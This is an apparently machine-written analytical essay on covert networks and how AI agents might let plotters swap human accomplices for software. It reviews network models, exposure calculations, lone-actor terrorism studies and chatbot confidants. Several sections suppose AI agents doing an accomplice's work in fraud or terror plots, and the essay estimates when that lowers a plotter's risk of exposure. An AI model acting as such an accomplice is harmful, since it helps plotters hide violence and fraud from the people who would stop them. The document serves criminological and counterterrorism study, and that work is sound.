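# How AI agents change the trade-off between capability and secrecy in covert groups

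## Why covert groups give up capability to stay secret

A covert network, also called a dark network, is a set of people who pursue a shared aim while hiding the aim, their membership or both. Examples include drug-trafficking rings, terrorist cells and price-fixing cartels, but also some groups that most people would admire. In a University of Arizona interview, the public-management scholar Brinton Milward cites Claus von Stauffenberg's plot to kill Hitler, which counts as a dark network because it was illegal under Nazi law. Members of a covert network need one another to get anything done, but the plan can leak through anyone who knows it. Researchers call the choice between organising to get more done and organising to stay hidden the efficiency-security trade-off.

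A man who wants to defraud a bank but does not understand its accounts has to find someone who does. Asking is risky, because a person who refuses still knows what he asked. An accomplice (a person who knowingly helps with a plot, whether or not they belong to a lasting group) supplies the missing skill, but may also expose the plot by boasting to a friend, quarrelling over the money or coming under police watch for an unrelated reason. The plotter can limit this risk by telling the accomplice less, which makes the accomplice less useful, or by meeting rarely, which slows the work. He can also work alone and settle for a smaller fraud.

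A legitimate firm in the same position would advertise the job. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008) based much of their argument in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* on that difference. They argued that scholars of international relations had overlooked how secrecy affects trust and coordination. In their view, those scholars had taken from the study of companies the idea that an illicit network can grow easily, by adding a link to somebody with the right expertise when a new problem arises. Members of a network have no legitimate authority to settle their disputes, so they rely on reputation and on the expectation that favours will be returned. They therefore need more trust in each other than employees do.

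### Efficiency against security

The standard statement of the trade-off comes from Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007), in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks*: "criminal network participants face a consistent trade-off between organizing for efficiency or security". Duxbury and Haynie (2019), in *Criminal network security*, describe security as keeping operations covert and evading the police. Efficiency means the ability to carry out illegal operations well and keep a place in the market, though researchers usually measure it more narrowly, by how easily people in the group can communicate. The economic model in Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), *How to Organize Crime*, starts from the premise that spreading information through a criminal organisation helps its members cooperate but leaves them more vulnerable to law enforcement.

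Morselli and his co-authors added that the balance depends on what the group is for. Their key variable is "time to task", roughly the time between planning and action. Traffickers want money soon and repeatedly, so their time to task is short. They organise for quick communication and add what security they can. Terrorists can wait months or years for one operation, so they put secrecy first and accept slow, awkward coordination.

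Two cases illustrated the argument: Valdis Krebs's map of the people behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a drug-trafficking network in Canada. The economic study *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) summarises the contrast that Morselli and his co-authors drew between them. The terrorist network had fewer connections, longer paths between people and nobody in a central position, while the traffickers formed tighter clusters around a core of well-connected people. Among the traffickers, each helper who took no direct part in the crime dealt with a single person in the core. In the terrorist network, such helpers linked people who would otherwise have been far apart, so a terrorist group that dropped its helpers would lose connections as well as labour.

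### Secret societies and price-fixers

Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, began from the observation that all relationships rest on people knowing something about each other, which is knowledge that conspirators want to limit. Erickson (1981), in *Secret Societies and Social Structure*, offered a working definition of a secret society as any "persisting pattern of relationship" that connects people who take part in hidden activities. Oliver (2014), in the review *Covert networks*, still considered this definition in many ways the best available.

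Erickson's more lasting influence concerns recruitment. Later researchers took from her the idea that people who run risks together turn first to those they already trust, such as relatives and friends. This protects them but also limits what they can do, because a plotter trusts few people, and those few may not include a competent bookkeeper, chemist or engineer. A plotter who recruits someone else for their skills gives up some of that protection.

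Baker and Faulkner (1993), in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, used unusually good records to reconstruct three price-fixing conspiracies in heavy electrical equipment, one each in switchgear, transformers and turbines. Employees of General Electric, Westinghouse and other manufacturers had secretly fixed prices in the 1950s. The charges covered 1956 to 1959 and goods worth about $1.7 billion a year, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*. Switchgear and transformers involved fairly routine decisions, but turbines required the conspirators to exchange and digest far more information.

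Organisation theory held that legal businesses handle information-heavy work best when they decentralise and routine work best under a hierarchy. OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"* recounts that three price-fixing conspiracies did the reverse. The information-heavy turbine conspiracy was the most centralised, while the other two had a looser, two-tier structure with a buffer between senior and junior men. Baker and Faulkner argued that complicated decisions made in secret need face-to-face meetings and the involvement of top executives, who would ordinarily have kept well away.

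Being at the centre of a conspiracy's contacts raised a participant's chance of a guilty verdict more than any other factor. For top executives, taking part in the centralised turbine scheme raised it too. Participants in the decentralised conspiracies also faced a higher chance of conviction, which fits the theory badly because decentralisation should have protected them. Still, the turbine case shows that the difficulty of the thinking, more than the amount of work, forced people into risky contact.

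### How firm the evidence is

One price-fixing case and one map of a terrorist attack are weak evidence for a general law. In *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, Crossley, Edwards and colleagues (2012) complained that almost everyone who claimed empirical support for the trade-off cited Krebs's map, which covers the participants in a single operation and shows little of the wider movement behind them. They used a Home Office list of 1,992 court appearances by 1,214 people to study the British suffragettes, whose campaign became markedly more secretive in its last phase, from 1913 to 1914. As the movement went underground, its network became less dense (a smaller share of all possible pairs of people had a tie) and its ties became less concentrated on a few individuals. Comparing a movement with its own past gives better evidence than comparing two unlike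 groups, but the list includes only people who ended up in court.

The contrast between terrorists and criminals has less support than the trade-off itself. Crossley and colleagues doubted it from the start, because the Provisional IRA robbed banks and smuggled goods to fund itself, and because militants often have to respond to opponents at short notice. Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, conclude from the later literature that the evidence does not consistently support a sharp divide between the two kinds of group. Even among the drug-trafficking organisations in their simulation, neither efficiency nor security was always the better choice. Organisations run for efficiency did better under light enforcement, while those run for security survived better as arrests increased.

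The balance also shifts over the life of a single plot. DAIS's *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks*, a summary from a military research programme, reports that the networks behind 11 attacks became more connected as the year of the attack approached, and much less connected afterwards, when law enforcement broke them up. We would expect this rise if members put off contact until they need it for the work. Some of the rise may appear only because investigators tend to know most about the final months.

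Theorists also disagree about what secrecy requires. Some favor as few ties as possible, so that one arrest leads to few others. Others favor close-knit groups, in which loyalty and mutual watchfulness make it less likely that anybody talks at all. Crossley and colleagues point out that the first camp is concerned with how much damage a compromised person does, and the second with how likely a compromise is. A cell structure, with small, tight groups and few links between them, is meant to limit both. The extreme case is "leaderless resistance", in which individuals or small cells act for a common cause without contact, so they cannot betray one another but also cannot coordinate.

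The amount of capability a group must give up to stay secret can also change. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam who worked with Dutch police intelligence found that criminal networks adapted to crackdowns by becoming less visible while keeping up their activity, and in some cases increasing it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks?*. Members of a covert network can sometimes find a way of working that hides them better with little loss of capability. AI agents might be another way to do this, and might weaken the trade-off considerably.

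### What accomplices supply and how they expose a plot

Oliver warns against writing as if somebody designed these networks, since there is no evidence that members can see the whole structure or plan it. The decision that people in a plot actually face is smaller, namely whether to bring in one more person. What that person may contribute falls under six heads:

- Labour, meaning hours of work that the others cannot fit in.
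- Skill, from technical knowledge to the practised judgement of someone who has done the job before.
- Physical presence: someone has to stand in a place, carry things or hand them over. The drug trade runs on people who package and sell.
- Access, in the form of a job, a key or a good name with a supplier, which gets one person past a barrier that stops strangers.
- Money. Most suffragette funds, for instance, passed through the headquarters of the largest organisation before going out again to activists.
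- Moral support, the company and approval that keep people committed. One argument for close-knit covert groups is that they sustain solidarity and a readiness for self-sacrifice.

Accomplices can also cause exposure, which is the discovery of a plot or a participant by the authorities or by anyone who would tell them. This can happen in four ways. First, an accomplice may betray the group out of conscience, fear, a grievance or hope of a reward. Second, the police may arrest an accomplice over a different matter, learn about the plot in questioning, and use what they learn to find the next person. Third, even if everyone is loyal, accomplices have to meet or send messages to work together, and a third party may be watching or listening. Fourth, accomplices go on seeing their relatives, colleagues and neighbours, so each one adds a circle of acquaintances who may wonder about an absence or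 a new source of cash.

The two lists do not match item by item. A person who contributes only money may know very little, while someone who contributes skill often has to understand the plan to use that skill. A lone actor, who carries out an attack without accomplices, avoids the risks they bring but gives up most of their help.

### When software does an accomplice's work

Researchers who model covert networks often call the human participants "agents". An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) quotes two definitions. The older one, by Wooldridge and Jennings, requires autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. The newer one, by Mitchell and colleagues, describes "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments",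 meaning environments where the system cannot know beforehand how each step will turn out.

In late 2026, the typical AI agent is a large language model that can browse the web, write and run programs, and perhaps use an email or payment account. A user gives it a goal, which it breaks into steps. It takes a step, reads the result and revises its plan, and repeats this, sometimes for hours. Several agents may divide a large job.

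Campedelli argues that criminologists should stop regarding AI solely as a tool that people use. He is mainly concerned with how AI agents interact with one another, but the distinction between a tool and an agent also matters for small plots. With a better tool, the plotter in the earlier example can work faster, but he still needs someone who understands the accounts. An AI agent might do the accounts instead. Substitution means giving an AI agent work that an accomplice would otherwise have done, and any change in the trade-off depends on it.

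AI agents seem most able to replace people in computer work and in skills that consist of knowledge and reasoning. They seem least able to replace physical presence, or access that depends on years of employment or acquaintance. They have no savings to contribute. It is unclear whether talking to one can give moral support, though people do confide in chatbots.

AI agents also carry different risks from human members. The police cannot arrest an AI agent or offer it a lighter sentence, and it has no relatives who might notice its absences. But it may refuse the work. Many AI agents also run on the computers of a provider, the company that operates the model, which can see or keep records of what they do. A plotter who replaces the bookkeeper with such an agent may therefore expose the plot to the provider.

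There are three competing views of how AI agents will change the trade-off between capability and secrecy. The first is that agents remove the need for accomplices, so one person or a handful can attempt what used to take a group, without involving the people through whom such plots are discovered. The second is that plotters will be exposed through AI companies and their records instead of through accomplices, and so will remain about as visible as before. The third is that most serious plots are limited by a shortage of human help that software cannot provide, so the largest gains will go to organisations that already have people, money and premises.

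## What mathematical models predict when an AI agent replaces a member

Economists, mathematicians and political scientists built the standard models of covert networks to explain why covert groups take the shapes they do, or how long a secret can last. None of these models includes AI agents, but in each one, involving another person has some drawback, so one can remove a person, give the work to software and see what changes. The result depends heavily on what causes that drawback in the model.

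### Scoring the shape of a network

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, put it in the links between people. They draw a group as a graph, with a point for each of its n members and a link between any two who communicate directly, and look for the graph that best balances secrecy against coordination. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, a review of this literature, set out the two quantities involved. The first measures how easily information travels:

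I(g) = n(n − 1) / (sum of the shortest distances over all ordered pairs of members)

The distance between two members is the smallest number of links a message has to cross. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so I(g) equals 1 when everybody talks directly to everybody else, and it falls as messages take longer routes. The second quantity measures secrecy:

S(g) = sum over all members of aᵢuᵢ

Here aᵢ is the probability that the authorities expose member i, and uᵢ is the share of the network that stays hidden afterwards. S(g) is therefore the expected share of the group that stays hidden after one member is exposed. The best network has the highest product of I(g) and S(g), so a group that communicates perfectly still scores zero if nobody stays hidden.

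In the simplest case, every member is equally likely to be the one exposed, so aᵢ = 1/n. Each of that member's dᵢ links then exposes the person at the other end with probability p, the link detection probability. The group loses that member and, on average, p·dᵢ others, so the expected fraction that stays hidden is uᵢ = (n − 1 − p·dᵢ)/n.

The star is one of two network shapes that matter. In a star, one central member is linked to everyone, and the others are linked only to him. He is one step from each of the n − 1 others, and they are two steps from one another, so the distances add up to 2(n − 1)² and I(g) = n/(2(n − 1)). The star has n − 1 links with two ends each, which gives S(g) = (n − 1)(n − 2p)/n². Multiplying I(g) by S(g) gives a score of (n − 2p)/(2n).

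In a complete graph, each member is linked to all n − 1 others, so I(g) is 1 and the score is S(g) = (n − 1)(1 − p)/n. The star and the complete graph score the same at p = 1/2 for any group of more than two members. Lindelauf and colleagues showed that, in this case, no connected network scores higher than the better of these two. With ten members and p = 0.7, the star scores 0.43 and the complete graph 0.27. At p = 0.2, the star scores 0.48 and the complete graph 0.72, because the group loses little by letting everyone talk when the authorities rarely manage to follow a link.

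Assuming equal risk favours a star, because the person in the middle is the most likely to attract attention. In a second version of the model, a member's risk grows with the number of his links: aᵢ = (dᵢ + 1)/(2m + n), where m is the total number of links, and an exposed member gives away all his direct contacts. In a star of ten, the centre carries 36% of the exposure risk, and if the authorities find him they find everyone. The star's score drops to 0.29, against 0.40 if risk were equal and exposed members still gave away all their contacts. The complete graph scores zero. Ten people with three contacts each, arranged so that nobody is more than two steps from anybody else, score 0.36. This arrangement does better than the star because no member is both likely to be exposed and able to give away the whole group. The optimal networks in this version are rings with extra links, wheels, and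 other forms that the 2008 discussion paper *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* describes as "cellular-like".

Replacing one member of the ten-person star with software lowers the score from 0.43 to 0.42 if p is 0.7 and the agent is not counted in the graph. By this score, the group is slightly worse off for needing fewer people, which is the opposite of what the trade-off would suggest. This happens because S(g) measures how far the damage spreads once the authorities have exposed somebody, and leaves out the benefit of having one fewer person who might be exposed. The model compares shapes for a group of fixed size, so it is a poor guide to how large the group should be.

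Another result in Chuang and D'Orsogna's review does depend on size. If everyone in a group knows everyone else, so that one capture exposes them all, the group is very likely to be detected once it has more than about 1/(2p²) members, where p is again the chance of detecting a link. Doubling p cuts that number to a quarter. In this model, tighter surveillance gives large, close-knit groups a strong reason to shrink, and software that let them do so without losing skills would become more useful to them as police got better at detecting links.

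These shapes are theoretical optima that real groups may not match, but *On heterogeneous covert networks* found that the framework explained most features of the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing.

### Members who hold each other's secrets

In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, the danger comes from what members know about one another. Each member has a piece of compromising information about himself, such as his identity, his whereabouts or incriminating evidence, and can choose to give it to another member. Sharing these secrets helps the group make its members work. Everyone is better off if everyone works, but each member gives up more by working than he gains from his own effort. Members are therefore tempted to leave the work to others, and no court will enforce their agreements. If Ann has given Bob her secret, Bob can punish her for slacking, and that threat keeps her working. But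 if the police detect Bob, they also detect Ann.

For example, suppose a group has four members, and it gains 1 for each member who hands over a secret and loses 2 for each detection. The police independently detect A and B with probability 1/4 each, and C and D with some higher probability β. If A gives his secret to B, the group loses more only when the police detect B and would not have caught A anyway. The extra loss is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 on average, well below the gain of 1, so A and B pair up.

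C can then confide in D, with an expected loss of 2β(1 − β), or in A or B. Because A and B are already linked, C would fall if the police caught either of them. The chance of that is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16, so the expected loss is 2(1 − β) × 7/16. D is therefore the safer confidant when β is below 7/16, and the four split into two separate pairs, called binary cells in the paper. Above 7/16, C and D do better to confide in A or B, and A and B become the hub of a small hierarchy.

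If the police instead find people through their criminal activity, the best arrangement is a hub who holds everybody's secrets and does no criminal work himself, so the police never detect him. With four members, this arrangement is worth 3 to the group, compared with 1/2 for two pairs. Baccara and Bar-Isaac thought it resembled what prosecutors believed about the top of the Mafia. They also found that police who spread a fixed budget evenly over all suspects sometimes lead a group to form efficient pairs. Leaving one suspect alone and watching the others equally can then harm the group more, because it leads the members to form a less efficient hierarchy.

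A covert group would do best with full cooperation and no exchange of secrets. People often cannot sustain this, because members who shirk face no threat. An AI agent has no share in the proceeds and no effort to save, so its user needs no hold over it. If it does the work of one accomplice, the plotter gets the benefit of 1 and saves the 3/8. If it does everybody's work, the best organisation has no links at all, which the model calls "anarchy". Human groups fall back on anarchy when links are too risky, and they cooperate less as a result. With software, a group could do without links and lose no output.

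The benefit is smaller if a provider runs the agent, because the user then has a link to the provider in the model. If there were a one-in-four chance that the provider's records led the police to A, the loss from that link would be 3/8, the same as from confiding in B. So replacing a single accomplice helps the plotter only if the provider is less likely than the accomplice to give him away. The comparison changes if the agent replaces several accomplices, because one link to a provider may replace the links to all of them.

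### Control and the paperwork it needs

Threats are of little use to a leader who does not know what his people are doing. Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* examines how terrorist groups monitor and discipline their members, and whether their methods make them easier to catch. An earlier paper, *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008), presents a formal model. In it, a leader knows which action, θ, would best serve the cause. The operative who will carry it out prefers a different action, θ − d, where d is the gap between the two actions. The leader can send a message explaining what he wants, but every message raises the risk that the government identifies him and so lowers the chance of success.

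Shapiro gives three reasons why d is seldom zero. People recruited because they are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Underground operatives and their leaders get different information about how the public is reacting. Isolation also distorts judgement, until a cell values action for its own sake. The Provisional IRA, Russian revolutionaries and al-Qaeda in Iraq all had trouble with members who went further than their leaders wanted.

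Leaders respond as other managers do, by requiring reports and accounts. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) describes members of the Italian Red Brigades who spent more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. Leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters, and an al-Qaeda commander complained that an explosives expert had not handed in his receipts after a family trip. Shapiro argues that groups keep such records, knowing that intelligence agencies may find them, because a large or long campaign gets out of control without them.

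An AI agent that did as its user asked would bring d to zero. It would not pad its expenses or start a private feud, so nobody would need to check its receipts. Whether AI agents do obey in this way is a question for the evidence on refusal and reporting. But obedience does not remove the need to share information. In the model, an operative who wants exactly what the leader wants still lacks the leader's information, and somebody has to give it to him. An AI agent likewise has only the information about the plan that the user gives it, usually in writing, or that it can infer from the task. Someone who works alone can keep a plan in his head, but to delegate to software he has to spell out at least part of it. Replacing a member with an AI agent may therefore eliminate the records that come from distrust and create new ones that come from giving instructions.

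### How often people give a secret away

The models so far ask who is linked to whom. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, ignored structure and asked only how many people know and for how long. His targets were conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings, which he wanted to show would need far too many silent participants. He assumed that one leak from any insider, deliberate or accidental, is enough to end the conspiracy. If each of N people has a probability p of leaking in a given year, the expected rate of failure is

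φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the chance that the secret is out after t years is L = 1 − e^(−φt).

He estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. He used 30,000 people and six years for the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; 6,700 people and 25 years for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and 500 people and six years for misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory. Assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, he got values for p of 4.09, 4.20 and 245 in a million per person per year. He deliberately used the lowest value, about four in a million, as a best case for the conspirators. At that rate, a group can keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years with at most 2,531 people, for ten years with at most 1,257, and for a century with at most 125.

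Readers found a mathematical error within days. In a comment headed *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a user called nmrqip pointed out that the formula assumes a constant failure rate, but Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die. The resulting curve showed the chance that the secret had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. Grimes accepted the point, and his *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate year by year. It noted that his conclusions did not change because they rested on groups of constant size.

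A second mathematical problem persisted in later work. Because φ can never exceed 1, the model allows at most one expected leak per unit of time, however many people are involved, so the answer for a very large group depends on the unit. In 2016 Grimes counted time in years and calculated that some 714,000 drug-company employees hiding a cancer cure would have a 95% chance of exposure after a little over three years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted time in weeks and calculated that about 887,000 drug-company employees would reach the same chance of exposure after 45 weeks. The larger number of people explains very little of that difference. The cap has no practical effect for a group of eight.

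The more damaging objections concern p itself. Another commenter on the 2016 paper noted that one of the three estimates is more than fifty times the other two, and that nobody can extract a general value from such a set. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, added several more:

- All three cases are conspiracies that came to light. Nobody can count the ones that never did, so the sample may make secrets look leakier than they are.
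- Grimes counted whole institutions as conspirators, when most of their staff knew nothing. He did this on purpose, to keep p low.
- The people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them, a point Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith. They were employees who came across the wrongdoing. The model, however, is about conspirators who talk.
- Many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim, and later exposure does not undo them.

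The first two objections have opposite effects, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger. The last objection is the most relevant to a violent plot, which needs to stay hidden for months but usually has no secret to protect after the attack.

Grimes's figures also give implausible results for small groups. For eight people, a p of four in a million gives a yearly risk of about 0.003%, and even his highest estimate gives only 0.2%. If those figures held for criminal plots, having accomplices would add almost no risk. They come from salaried employees of large organisations, most of whom had nothing to tell, and they cover only leaks from inside, not the other ways an accomplice can expose a plot. The model's form, in which risk grows with each person who knows, is useful here, but its value for p cannot be applied to such groups.

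### Eight people, or one person with AI agents

The same form gives a simple way to calculate how replacing a member with an AI agent changes exposure. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from data.

Take a plot that needs eight people. Each has a 5% chance per year of exposing it, by whatever route, and the eight risks are independent. The chance that all eight get through the year is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the plot has a 34% chance of exposure. Now suppose that one person does the same work with AI agents. He still carries his own 5%. The agents add a risk r that their records expose the plot, through the provider or through someone who obtains the records from it. The total becomes

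1 − 0.95(1 − r)

If r is 5%, the risk is about 10%, less than a third of what the group faced. If r is 50%, the risk is more than 50%. The two arrangements are equally risky when 1 − r = 0.95⁷, or when r is about 30%.

This break-even point is high because r is counted only once. Each of seven accomplices could separately expose the group, whereas seven agents on one account share a single set of records. If the agents ran through several providers that did not share information, r would have to be split into a separate risk of detection for each provider, and these risks would add up much as the accomplices' do.

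The break-even point also moves with the risk that each person brings, about which we know very little:

| Yearly risk per person | Exposure risk with eight people | Break-even r for one person with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 34% | 30% |
| 10% | 57% | 52% |

A plotter whose accomplices are likely to expose the plot may be safer using agents, even if the provider is watchful, but if the accomplices are reliable, a modest chance that the provider notices is enough to make agents the greater risk. With Grimes's highest estimate for p, the break-even r would be under 0.2%. A close-knit group of relatives therefore has much less secrecy to gain from substitution than someone who would have to recruit strangers.

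Replacing only some of the accomplices is less attractive than the table suggests. The group takes on all of r as soon as it starts using agents for the plot, but each accomplice it replaces offsets only part of that added risk. With r at 10%, a group of eight that replaces one person raises its risk from 34% to 37%. A second replacement brings the risk back to roughly where it began, and the group gains only from the third onward. Replacing all seven accomplices lowers the risk to 14.5%. If the assumptions held, we would expect agents to affect secrecy most when they replace every accomplice, and to have little or no effect when an existing group adds a few agents to its staff.

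Independence is the weakest of those assumptions. One arrest often leads to another, and a single informer or wiretap may cover the whole group. When risks overlap, the group's risk is below 34%, and the break-even r falls with it. In the extreme case, anything that exposes one member exposes all eight, so the group faces the same 5% risk as one person, and any r above zero makes the agents the worse option. The plotter's own 5% may change too, because he no longer has to meet anyone but has also lost the people who might have told him he was being careless.

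The example assumes that one person with agents can do what eight people did. Comparing the two on exposure alone is fair only if that assumption holds.

### A capable group of one

The network models cannot test that condition, because they derive what a group can do from its size and structure. In the score of Lindelauf and colleagues, one person has no pairs, so I(g) is zero divided by zero. S(g) is zero, since his exposure leaves nobody hidden. Baccara and Bar-Isaac measure output by the number of members who cooperate, and they assume that anyone who works alone ends up worse off. Shapiro's model requires a leader and at least one follower. Grimes's formula can be applied to a group of one, but it has no term for capability. These simplifications are sensible if capability comes from people working together, but they exclude the case that matters most here, a single person who can do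 a great deal.

*A game of hide and seek in networks* comes closest to allowing for an AI agent that replaces a member. In that model, a leader designs a network and picks a place in it. The authorities then inspect one member and see everyone linked to that person. If they find the leader, he incurs a penalty. If they miss him, he gets a benefit that rises with the number of people he is still connected to, but the model doesn't specify how steeply.

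Suppose there are ten people, the leader's penalty for being found is 10, and the benefit equals the number of people still connected, counting the leader. One of the best designs is a well-connected core of five, each with one outer member attached. The leader is one of the outer five. He has a 20% chance of being found and otherwise keeps a group of eight, so his expected payoff is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4. If all ten stayed isolated, his risk would drop to 10%, but he would have no one else in his group, and his expected payoff would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1.

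In this model, AI agents would raise the value of working alone. If that value rose from 1 to 6 while a group of eight was still worth 8, isolation would yield 4.4, the same as the group. Isolation would therefore become the better choice once one person could achieve more than three quarters of what eight could do together, because the lower risk makes up for the difference. That fraction depends on the penalty and the number of people, both of which are invented here, and the calculation leaves out any risk from the agents' own records. The model also still includes nine other isolated people, who protect the leader because the authorities might inspect any of them instead. The value of one person working alone can't be derived from a network model and has to be estimated from evidence about what people have managed to do without a group.

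## What lone attackers can and cannot do without a group

Most of the evidence on people who act without a group concerns terrorists, because researchers have collected their cases and coded what each attacker did beforehand. Researchers disagree about who counts as a lone attacker. Some require that nobody else had any part in the plot, while others accept one or two helpers, or even orders from an organisation, as long as one person carries out the attack.

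*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorist attacks. It found no common profile, and the attacks were rarely sudden. In 79% of cases, other people knew of the attacker's extremist ideology. In 64%, family or friends knew that he intended to take part in terrorism, and in 58% somebody knew specifics of his research, planning or preparation. *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a systematic review by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder of 109 works published up to April 2020, reports that a third of the 119 had tried to recruit others and one in six had asked a religious, political or civic leader for some kind of approval.

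These percentages are probably too high. The sample includes people whom the police arrested before they could attack, often because somebody had talked. After an attack, relatives may also remember a vague worry as knowledge.

### How alone they are

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied fewer people in more detail, coding 55 cases from Europe and North America on 198 variables. About three quarters of the 55 had carried out an attack, and the police had arrested the rest at an advanced stage of planning. Forty-three of the cases came from the dataset used in the earlier study, so the two studies are not independent. The researchers also picked the cases with the fullest information, which may favour attackers who had many people around them who could be interviewed.

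Of the 55 attackers, 62% had contact with people who were clearly radical, extremist or terrorist, and 31% had at some point belonged to a radical or extremist group. Practical help was less common. Others helped with planning in 16% of cases and with preparation in 29%. Someone else pressed or guided the attacker to act in only two cases. Another 78% figure, for outside encouragement or justification for violence, includes people who had only read or watched extremist material, so it does not measure personal contact.

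Drawing on this and related work, *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017) argued that researchers should consider dropping the "lone wolf" as a type. The phrase suggests a cunning, deadly attacker who chose solitude, but few of the 125 people in the full dataset fitted that description. The researchers believed the dataset covered nearly every case in Western Europe and North America from 1978 to 2015. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", did fit the description, but the paper treats both as exceptions.

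They also argued that many lone actors are alone because nobody would join them, or because they got on badly with potential partners. Brunon Kwiecien, whom Polish police arrested in 2012 over a suspected plot against parliament, appears to have gone ahead alone after failing to recruit a cell. David Copeland, who bombed London in 1999, may also have tried to form a cell.

An article in War on the Rocks defended the older vocabulary, replying that it is hardly news that these attackers are not completely isolated, and that "lone actor" was never meant literally. Much of the dispute is about words, since both sides accept that most of these people had ties to others. *Scattered Attacks* starts from the same finding and adds that lone attacks cluster in time and place, which would be odd if each attacker had arrived at the idea by himself.

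The kind of tie an attacker has to other people matters more for this trade-off than the label he is given. An accomplice who helps him prepare usually knows that he is planning something, while a preacher or an online acquaintance who strengthens his convictions need not. In about two thirds of the 55 cases, there is no sign that anybody helped with preparation, so an AI agent would have had no accomplice to replace. It could have made those attackers more capable, but not much safer by removing people from the plot. The gain in secrecy would go to people like Kwiecien, who want help and have to expose themselves to look for it.

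### Why they tell people

Leakage means the signs of intent an attacker gives other people before an attack. *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) describes a Maryland teenager who wrote a plan for two school shootings and told someone he had met in hospital about the document. That person went to the police, who arrested the teenager in April 2024.

Estimates of how many lone actors leak vary widely. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, found in a European study that 46% of perpetrators leaked. Kenyon and colleagues trace that figure to a sample of 120 people in 30 countries, and report much higher rates for the United States, 84% before the attacks of September 2001 and 76% after.

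Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. In the European sample, 35% of the leakage revealed only an extremist ideology, 44% gave some indication that the person intended to act, and 21% included details of the attack. If these are shares of the people who leaked, only about one lone actor in ten revealed any details. In the sample of 55, 86% told others about their convictions, but 26% revealed a specific intention, such as a wish to kill a particular person.

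People planning violence have good reason to keep quiet, but some tell others because they want approval, which one in six sought from a leader. Others want to belong. Studies reviewed by Kenyon and colleagues suggest that the status and sense of belonging gained by declaring oneself part of a movement can outweigh the value of a low profile. Many also want an audience. Paul Gill, who led the *Bombing Alone* study, calls this the lone-actor terrorist's dilemma: an attacker who has explained himself to nobody may be remembered as a madman, and his cause gets no credit.

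Hagy's figures fit the last explanation. She analysed 319 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States from 2001 to 2020, some alone and some in groups. Those who sought fame were about three times as likely as the others to announce or threaten an attack, or to post about it. Those obsessed with mass violence were about seven times as likely. The finding about fame is partly circular, because investigators often learn that an attacker wanted fame from the same posts that count as leakage. The measure also includes livestreams of the attack, which come too late to help anyone prevent it.

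Lone attackers are also often careless about secrecy. Only 26% of the 55 lone actors took any steps to keep their plots secret. On average, the 55 began leaking information about their plots before making most of their practical preparations, and often months or years before the attack.

Leakage often does not lead to detection, however. While 86% of the 55 told somebody about their convictions, the authorities suspected only 27% of them of involvement in terrorism during the planning. One reason is that the signs are common among people who never attack anyone, so a friend who hears such talk is usually right to think that nothing will come of it. Of about 2,100 people sampled from the general population for *The Base Rate Study*, 23% knew of somebody with an extremist ideology and 8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence.

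### If the confidant is a chatbot

Some would-be attackers now confide in chatbots. No dataset of lone actors yet includes enough such cases to show what effect this has, so what follows is a prediction based on why people leak their plans.

Lone attackers who would once have confided in a friend for company or approval may no longer need to, because a chatbot can provide company at any hour and often something close to approval. But those who want fame, or want the public to understand their cause, still need a human audience. We should therefore expect attackers to confide less in friends and relatives, but to produce about as many manifestos, threats and public posts as before.

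The effect would also differ between ideologies. RUSI found that 45% of leakage by religiously inspired lone actors went to friends or family, compared with 18% of leakage by right-wing ones, who more often posted online. If lone actors confided in chatbots instead of friends or family, the police would lose more warnings about religiously inspired attackers than about right-wing ones.

Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that this loss has already begun. He cites attacks in 2025 and 2026 whose perpetrators had chatbot conversations that no relative, colleague or police analyst could see. Varga's firm developed a system for monitoring such conversations, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. His cases show that people planning violence talk to chatbots, but not that they would otherwise have told a person.

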